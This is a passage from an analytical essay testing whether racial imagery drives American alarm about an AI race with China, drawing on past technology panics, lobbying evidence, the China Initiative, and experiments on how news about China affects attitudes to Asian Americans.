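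Some of the examples are also weak. McInerney worries that biological metaphors in talk of an AI race echo social Darwinism. She quotes Frederick Kempe, the head of the Atlantic Council think tank, who wrote that Sputnik had awakened America's "animal spirits". Economists have used that phrase for business confidence since Keynes, and Kempe was talking about Americans.

### Four technology panics

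One way to test whether racial imagery causes the alarm is to look at rivals who were not Asian.

| Who feared whom | Military adversary? | Communist? | Asian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans and the Soviet Union, 1957 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The French and the United States, 1967 | No | No | No |
| Americans and Japan, 1980s | No | No | Yes |
| Americans and China, since 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, frightened Americans so much that they still call a technological shock from abroad a "Sputnik moment". They had already overestimated Nazi Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, and they went on to overestimate the Soviet missile force. In France, Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber's bestseller *The American Challenge* (1967) warned that American companies were taking over the European economy, even though the United States was a democratic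 ally and most of its executives were white.

People panicked in all four cases, so a rival does not have to be Asian, communist or a military adversary to cause alarm. Pulling ahead or catching up in a technology that people associate with power seems to be enough.

The French example does suggest what racial difference can add to worries about foreign competition. Servan-Schreiber explained American success by management, education and research. A generation later, Édith Cresson responded to Japanese success by comparing the Japanese to ants. Both were French and worried about an ally's companies, which makes the cases comparable, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

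Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is the closest precedent for today's AI race. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the ten-year project to build computers suited to AI in 1981 and launched it in 1982. The engineers wanted to combine logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules supplied by a programmer, with hardware that ran many processors at once. According to Colin Garvey's history of the project in *Pacific Historical Review*, it was open, international and free of military influence, and its planners did not intend to commercialise any technology. Japan invited Britain to take part.

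Many American computer experts nevertheless portrayed the project as a threat to the US economy. The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the writer Pamela McCorduck and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-founded companies that sold AI software. In response, the US Department of Defense began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, spending about $1 billion on it over ten years, and Britain started its Alvey Programme in 1984. Donahue describes the result in *The Next Generation Computer* as a decade of unprecedented investment in computing. By 1988 a magazine reviewer of Unger's *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) could mention "the panic felt in America and Europe" as a familiar fact. The Japanese project itself failed commercially.

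This history partly supports McInerney, because military danger cannot explain why an ally's civilian research caused such alarm. However, Japanese companies had been taking the memory chip market from American ones, which gave the experts a reason to expect further losses. Alvey, a similar programme run by a non-Asian ally, caused no comparable panic in Washington, but British computer companies were not taking markets from American ones. No European country had Japan's record in electronics, so a fair test isn't possible.

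Anti-communism is another possible cause of the alarm about China, though it can't explain the panic about Japan. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) found that Fox News presented AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat, as overreach by "the Left" and as a matter of individual responsibility. Hansen calls this a "red-techno scare". Fear of communism, unlike fear of Asians, can explain why the channel groups Beijing with American progressives. It would also fit General Moore's remark, since Americans in the 1950s often contrasted themselves with "godless" communists, and Congress added "under God" to the Pledge of Allegiance in 1954.

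The rivalry can therefore arise without racial imagery, which is most useful for explaining the tone of the alarm, the reasons people give for a rival's success, and which people in their own country they come to suspect.

### Security and profit

A government can fear a rival's technology whatever it thinks of the rival's people or character. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If the first country to build it might gain a decisive advantage, each country has reason to fear the other's research, even if both would prefer not to race.

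The Chinese government's conduct adds to the worry. It has used surveillance technology to repress Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and it claims Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticises Washington's strategy but accepts that the competition and the risks are real.

Prejudice could still affect which dangers officials notice. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo recalls that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in 2021 and 2022. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Officials described China as "authoritarian", which is a reason based on institutions. Judging whether it was the whole reason would require knowing how they treated other authoritarian states with similar ambitions.

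Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, puts more weight on commercial interest. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly places the real race among companies based mostly in the United States.

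*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives the evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most human mental work. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the government's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

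Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's interests, though both may be sincere.

Chinese policy supports a narrow version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, that the race to superintelligence may be largely an American story even though China and the US do compete in AI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and Transformer finds no concerted effort by the state to centralise computing power. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government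 set itself the goal of leading in AI by 2030.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Profit explains why lobbyists use the word, but not why it persuades the people they lobby. Security fears, anti-communism and racial imagery could all be part of the reason, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and McInerney can both be right.

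### Race talk since DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones and had reportedly cost only $5.6 million to train. In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, Povolny (2025) warns that this figure probably covered only a single training run, and collects reactions to the release. Some commentators called the release a Sputnik moment. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Povolny thinks that profit drives the race.

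Talk of winning has since become routine. The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican senator, Ted Cruz, and a Democratic senator, Maria Cantwell, on the need to beat China. In August 2026 Zuckerberg recommended actions that "slow geopolitical rivals", and the following month newspapers quoted Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

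These statements present AI as a contest with one winner, but they contain almost nothing about Chinese culture or people. McInerney's clearest examples of civilisational language date from 2019 to 2023. Nobody has counted such language in either period, so it would be rash to conclude that it has declined.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. One of the three themes Leach identified was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies build American values into their products. Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, warned senators against China's "state-driven" approach and contrasted it with Europe's "rights-driven" approach and America's "market-driven" one. This three-way contrast does not fit a division between East and West, which would group Europe with America.

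The working test from the first section is whether a speaker attributes conduct to what people are or to their institutions and incentives, and it gives different results for different speakers. In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This statement is chauvinistic, but it passes the test because it excludes every other country, not just China.

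At one of the hearings Leach studied, Senator Chris Coons said that "the Chinese" were insisting that AI "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese system". His claim had some basis, since Chinese regulators had published draft rules a month earlier requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". Coons's statement is about a party and its rules, so it passes too, although he attributed the officials' demand to a whole people.

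General Moore's remark is essentialist because he explained how a military would behave by its society's religious heritage, when he could have cited military law or the courts. Whether the remark is also racial depends on whether he would credit a Korean Presbyterian with the same moral compass.

Some evidence suggests that race talk makes cooperation harder. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line had made life difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing because Americans insist that it already is. Contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also warn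 that the framing could be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

But cooperation is still possible. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it saw itself in a war between civilisations. In spring 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

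### Is China ahead?

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Investment in the leading developers suggests the opposite. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Chinese laboratories also have fewer advanced chips. According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. Chan attributes this partly to the constraints on Chinese industry and partly to government policy.

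The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller, though the strongest models overall are still American. A January 2026 article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Chinese models as in dogged pursuit of American ones, sometimes closer and sometimes further behind. Chinese models also have customers abroad, including some American technology companies, because anyone can download them.

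Claims that China is winning the AI race are exaggerated, and the idea that Chinese engineers can only copy is badly out of date. Neither mistake is proof of prejudice. Americans also overestimated Soviet missiles, and Wang may have had a commercial motive, since his company sold AI services to the Pentagon.

### Changing the language

McInerney advises journalists, politicians and researchers to ask whether "arms race" is an accurate or useful description of AI development, much of which is civilian and commercial. In McInerney's view, they should also stop presenting the United States and China as irreconcilable civilisations, and explain Chinese policies by political and economic incentives and by racial ideologies within China, rather than by inherent cultural difference. McInerney also advises them not to treat Chinese people, in China or abroad, as extensions of the Chinese government.

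The advice about the term "arms race" would be sensible even if racial imagery had no influence, because the security dilemma is dangerous on its own. The rest of the advice does not require anyone to criticize Beijing less, and McInerney calls for criticism of the state's violence against Uyghurs. Coons could have made the same complaint about "Chinese regulators" instead of "the Chinese", which would also have been more accurate.

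## From rivalry with China to suspicion of Chinese people

McInerney's advice not to treat Chinese people as extensions of the Chinese government rests on the claim that when Americans decide a foreign state is a threat, they start to treat its people as its agents, and then suspect fellow citizens whose families came from there. Russell Jeung, co-founder of the campaign group Stop AAPI Hate, puts it more bluntly in New America's *What America's Fear of China Really Says About Us*, "When America China-bashes, then Chinese get bashed."

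Any of these steps can fail. Many Americans feared the Soviet government but felt sorry for the Russians who lived under it, and someone who distrusts a visiting student from Beijing may have no doubts about a Chinese American neighbour born in Ohio. Officials can make these steps more likely by speaking loosely. In 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called China a "whole-of-society" threat. He may have meant that Beijing can enlist companies and universities, but a listener could easily take him to mean that every Chinese person is a threat. Donald Trump reportedly said that "almost every student" who comes from China is a spy, which is harder to read charitably.

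### The killing of Vincent Chin

In Detroit in 1982, two white autoworkers beat Vincent Chin, a 27-year-old Chinese American draftsman, to death with a baseball bat. Japanese car imports were rising and Detroit's car industry was collapsing. One of the men told Chin that they were out of work because of people like him. Lee (2022) points out in *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* that Chin was not Japanese and did not work in the car industry.

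Chin's killing shows that anger at a foreign competitor can lead to violence against an American, even one whose family came from a different country. But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether the attackers would have behaved differently if politicians had talked less about Japan. The courts did not settle the motive either. Both men received probation for manslaughter. A federal jury later convicted one of them of violating Chin's civil rights, but an appeals court overturned the verdict and a second jury acquitted him in 1987.

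### The China Initiative

The case for a link between rivalry and suspicion is stronger when the suspicion comes from the government. On 1 November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against the theft of American technology for China's benefit. Lewis reports in *Criminalizing China* that by June 2020 Wray counted more than 2,000 active investigations that led back to the Chinese government. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu 2024) puts the number of people charged under the Initiative at 148. An MIT Technology Review investigation, cited by McInerney, found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that the programme had shifted its focus from economic espionage towards any case with a connection to China.

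About two dozen of the defendants were academic scientists, and the best known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After Chen's arrest in January 2021, prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. They alleged that he had not fully disclosed his ties to China when he applied for research grants, but they did not accuse him of spying. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later the government dropped the case and, as Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022) notes, admitted that it could no longer meet its burden of proof.

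The 88 per cent figure does not prove bias on its own, because a programme aimed at the Chinese government will mostly turn up people with ties to China, many of whom will be Chinese. Conviction rates are a better test. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, juries should convict defendants from different groups at similar rates, so a lower rate for one group suggests that prosecutors charged its members on weaker evidence.

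The lawyer Andrew Kim studied cases under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. He found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, MIT Technology Review reported in 2021. This is the best evidence of profiling in the courts, but it has limits. Researchers in this field usually infer ethnicity from names, as SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* explains for a dataset of 384 individual defendants, and a name cannot distinguish a Chinese visitor from a third-generation Chinese American. Defendants who flee to China also avoid conviction, even when the evidence against them is strong.

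According to *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants under the Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent after that. Most of this increase came before talk of an AI race with China took off in 2017, so such talk cannot have started it.

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022. In his speech announcing the decision, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended the department's actions as "driven by genuine national security concerns" and said the department was concerned with the Chinese government and its agents, not with people of Chinese descent. But he conceded that grouping cases under the name of one country had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He did not concede that this perception was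 true, though Kim's figures suggest that it may have been.

### Real spies

Olsen could point to real cases. Chinese agents had stolen semiconductor technology and specially developed seeds, and in 2021 the Chinese government hacked thousands of victims through Microsoft's email servers. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 incidents, 74 per cent of them from 2010 or later, although CSIS warns that some of the increase may come from fuller reporting. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes an organised system of hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration.

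AI companies are targets as well. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (Cook, 2026) is otherwise about discrimination, but it includes the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with taking the company's AI secrets to benefit firms in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Cook also mentions Charles Lieber, an American chemist with no Chinese ancestry, who was convicted after concealing money from a Chinese recruitment programme.

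The Chinese government does steal technology, and believing this doesn't require a racial theory. But it doesn't follow that ancestry is a useful clue to who is stealing. Screening scientists by surname would have missed Lieber, and it does nothing to stop hackers who never leave China. It also alienates people who could help. Olsen described Operation Fox Hunt, in which Chinese officials tried to force some Chinese nationals in the United States to return to China by threatening their relatives. The victims and witnesses in such cases are often Chinese, and they are less likely to call the FBI if they think it suspects them.

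### What scientists reported

In the largest survey of the people affected, Xie, Lin and colleagues asked 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities how safe they felt and what they planned to do. They conducted the survey between December 2021 and March 2022 and reported it in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), which *PNAS* published in 2023.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
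| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (past and current recipients only) | 45% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

These numbers are probably too high. An advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest ran the survey and recruited through Chinese American professional associations, so people whom the Initiative had hurt or frightened had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this. The reasons respondents gave are more informative than the totals. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. Only 38 per cent cited American officials' hostile rhetoric about the Chinese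 government or its policies.

Scientists who think about leaving also do not necessarily leave. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who started publishing in the United States and later moved to China. They conclude that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018, but their yearly counts give this little support. Across all fields, departures rose by 49 per cent between 2015 and 2018, from 715 to 1,062, and by 40 per cent between 2018 and 2021, to 1,490. Chinese universities were offering more money and better laboratories throughout this period, and the data end in 2021. The Initiative may still have been the deciding factor for some scientists. When Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer vision researcher in Los Angeles, announced plans to return to China, an article that circulated widely on Chinese social media thanked Trump for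 sending him. Zhu went on to run an AI institute at Peking University.

The evidence that investigations disrupted research is stronger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, ran its own inquiry into grant recipients' undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less afterwards. About half of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study were of Chinese heritage, so the damage extended beyond that group. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

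Cook's own results, however, show that in leading American departments of sociology, economics, chemistry and physics, Chinese men needed more citations than other men to get a job of a given prestige, while Chinese women needed fewer than other women. If fear of China were the main cause, it is hard to see why women should benefit. But professors' jobs reflect decades of hiring decisions, many made before the current rivalry.

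### Visas and citizenship

The policy argument continued after the Initiative ended. By 2024 House Republicans had introduced two bills to revive the program, according to Bick (2026). In mid-2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, especially those with links to the Communist Party or in sensitive technical fields. But that August Trump said the country would take 600,000 Chinese students. The historian Ian Shin, who works with Chinese students at the University of Michigan, said in January 2026 that some were changing their research plans because they feared they could not get back into the country after a summer abroad.

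Rules like these sort people by citizenship, which is not the same as ancestry. A government can argue that Beijing has more power over its own citizens, whose families may live within its reach. That argument is about institutions, and it is much weaker for someone who has become an American and doesn't apply to someone born one. *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans* (Zhao, 2026) reports that land and housing restrictions in some states have excluded Chinese Americans as well as Chinese nationals. An AI laboratory can likewise screen its staff by checking who has access to its models and who has undisclosed obligations abroad, or by treating anyone with a Chinese name as suspect.

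### Experiments on threat and prejudice

Polls suggest that many Americans' suspicion of China already extends to Chinese Americans. In a 2025 survey for the Asian American Foundation, one in four non-Asian Americans regarded Chinese Americans as a potential threat, according to The Star's *Poll finds quarter of non-Asian Americans consider Chinese-Americans a possible threat* (2025). Polls cannot show that news about China caused this, and prejudice can also influence views on foreign policy. Medenica and Ebner, in *What Racial Bias Has to Do With War*, find that white Americans with racist beliefs are more likely to favour military force abroad, especially against China.

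Experiments can separate the two, because researchers randomly assign what participants read. In a study of more than 1,200 Americans, Ralston, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, gave some participants a short text about their country's decline relative to China. The texts blamed nobody and did not mention Asian Americans. Even so, people who read about China's military rise scored 4 per cent higher on a scale of resentment towards Asian Americans than people who read no such text. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* reports a similar effect in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed its design and analysis in advance. The effect was strongest among Republicans, and it appeared even when the country under threat was not the United States.

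The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025) describes three experiments, with about 2,000 participants in total, that came closer to measuring discrimination than a questionnaire about resentment does. Each participant read a story about China and then rated 18 fictitious, American-born job applicants. After a story about Chinese espionage, participants rated Chinese American applicants as less friendly and trustworthy if the job was in marketing or in IT for a government contractor, but not if it was teaching history. Stories about China's domestic policies had no such effect. The espionage story also lowered the ratings of Russian Americans, so the applicants being Asian does not fully explain the reaction.

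Francis-Tan concludes in *How does the perception of China impact Americans' attitudes towards Asian Americans?* that the results fit statistical discrimination better than racial prejudice. Statistical discrimination means judging a person by what one believes about the average member of their group, without necessarily disliking the group. That would explain why the applicants for teaching jobs escaped discrimination, since a history teacher has little access to secrets. But it hardly excuses the participants, because the applicants were born in the United States and only their descent connected them to Chinese spies.

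The wording of news about China may affect attitudes to Chinese people more than its subject does. The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, and the research institute NORC showed people invented news reports that blamed intellectual property theft on either "China" or "the Chinese government". Bick reports that 28 per cent of those who read "the Chinese government" had a favourable view of Chinese immigrants, against 14 per cent of those who read "China". Those who read "the Chinese government" were also more likely to think that people of Chinese descent in America were more loyal to the United States than to China, by 21 per cent to 11 per cent. These are large differences for such a small change in wording, and I would want to see them repeated, but they directly support McInerney's advice on language.

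### Competent but cold

Psychologists often sort stereotypes by how competent and how warm people think a group is. Americans tend to see Asians as competent but cold, which Lee says produces envy and distrust. This stereotype resembles the picture of Asians as machines. Admiration offers little protection, because people fear a rival only if they think it is capable.

*The moral filter of patriotic prejudice* (He and Xie, 2022) reports an experiment from May 2021 in which about 4,000 American adults saw a photograph of an East Asian man and were randomly told that he lived in Beijing, Tokyo or New York. They rated him from 1 to 7 on trustworthiness and morality as well as the two usual traits, warmth and competence.

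| Average rating | Beijing | Tokyo | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.79 | 5.10 | 5.12 |
| Morality | 4.83 | 5.06 | 5.14 |
| Competence | 5.26 | 5.40 | 5.43 |
| Warmth | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.52 |

Participants rated the man as more competent than warm wherever he lived, as the stereotype predicts, but the study had no white man for comparison, so the ratings cannot show that race was the reason. Trust in him differed between Beijing and New York by 0.19 points among people who saw China as a minor threat and by 0.54 among those who saw it as a serious one. Lee goes too far in calling this relationship causal, because he and Xie randomised where the man lived but not how much participants feared China. People who already distrust Chinese people may find China more threatening for that reason.

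The similar scores for Tokyo and New York count against the claim that suspicion spreads. On average, participants gave lower ratings to the man in China but not to the Asian American. But in counties that voted heavily for Trump in 2016, ratings of trust and morality fell most steeply for the Asian American, and residents treated all three men as roughly the same kind of outsider.

These experiments show that some kinds of news about China can make Americans somewhat more hostile to Asian Americans, but none of them used a story about AI, and there seems to be no published test of whether coverage of the AI race does the same. Its effect could be stronger, since the stereotype already associates Asians with computers, or weaker, since much of the coverage is about chips and share prices. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could give people the same article about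 America falling behind, changing only the technology (AI or shipbuilding) and the rival (China or France), and then ask them to rate Asian American applicants for a job at an AI laboratory.
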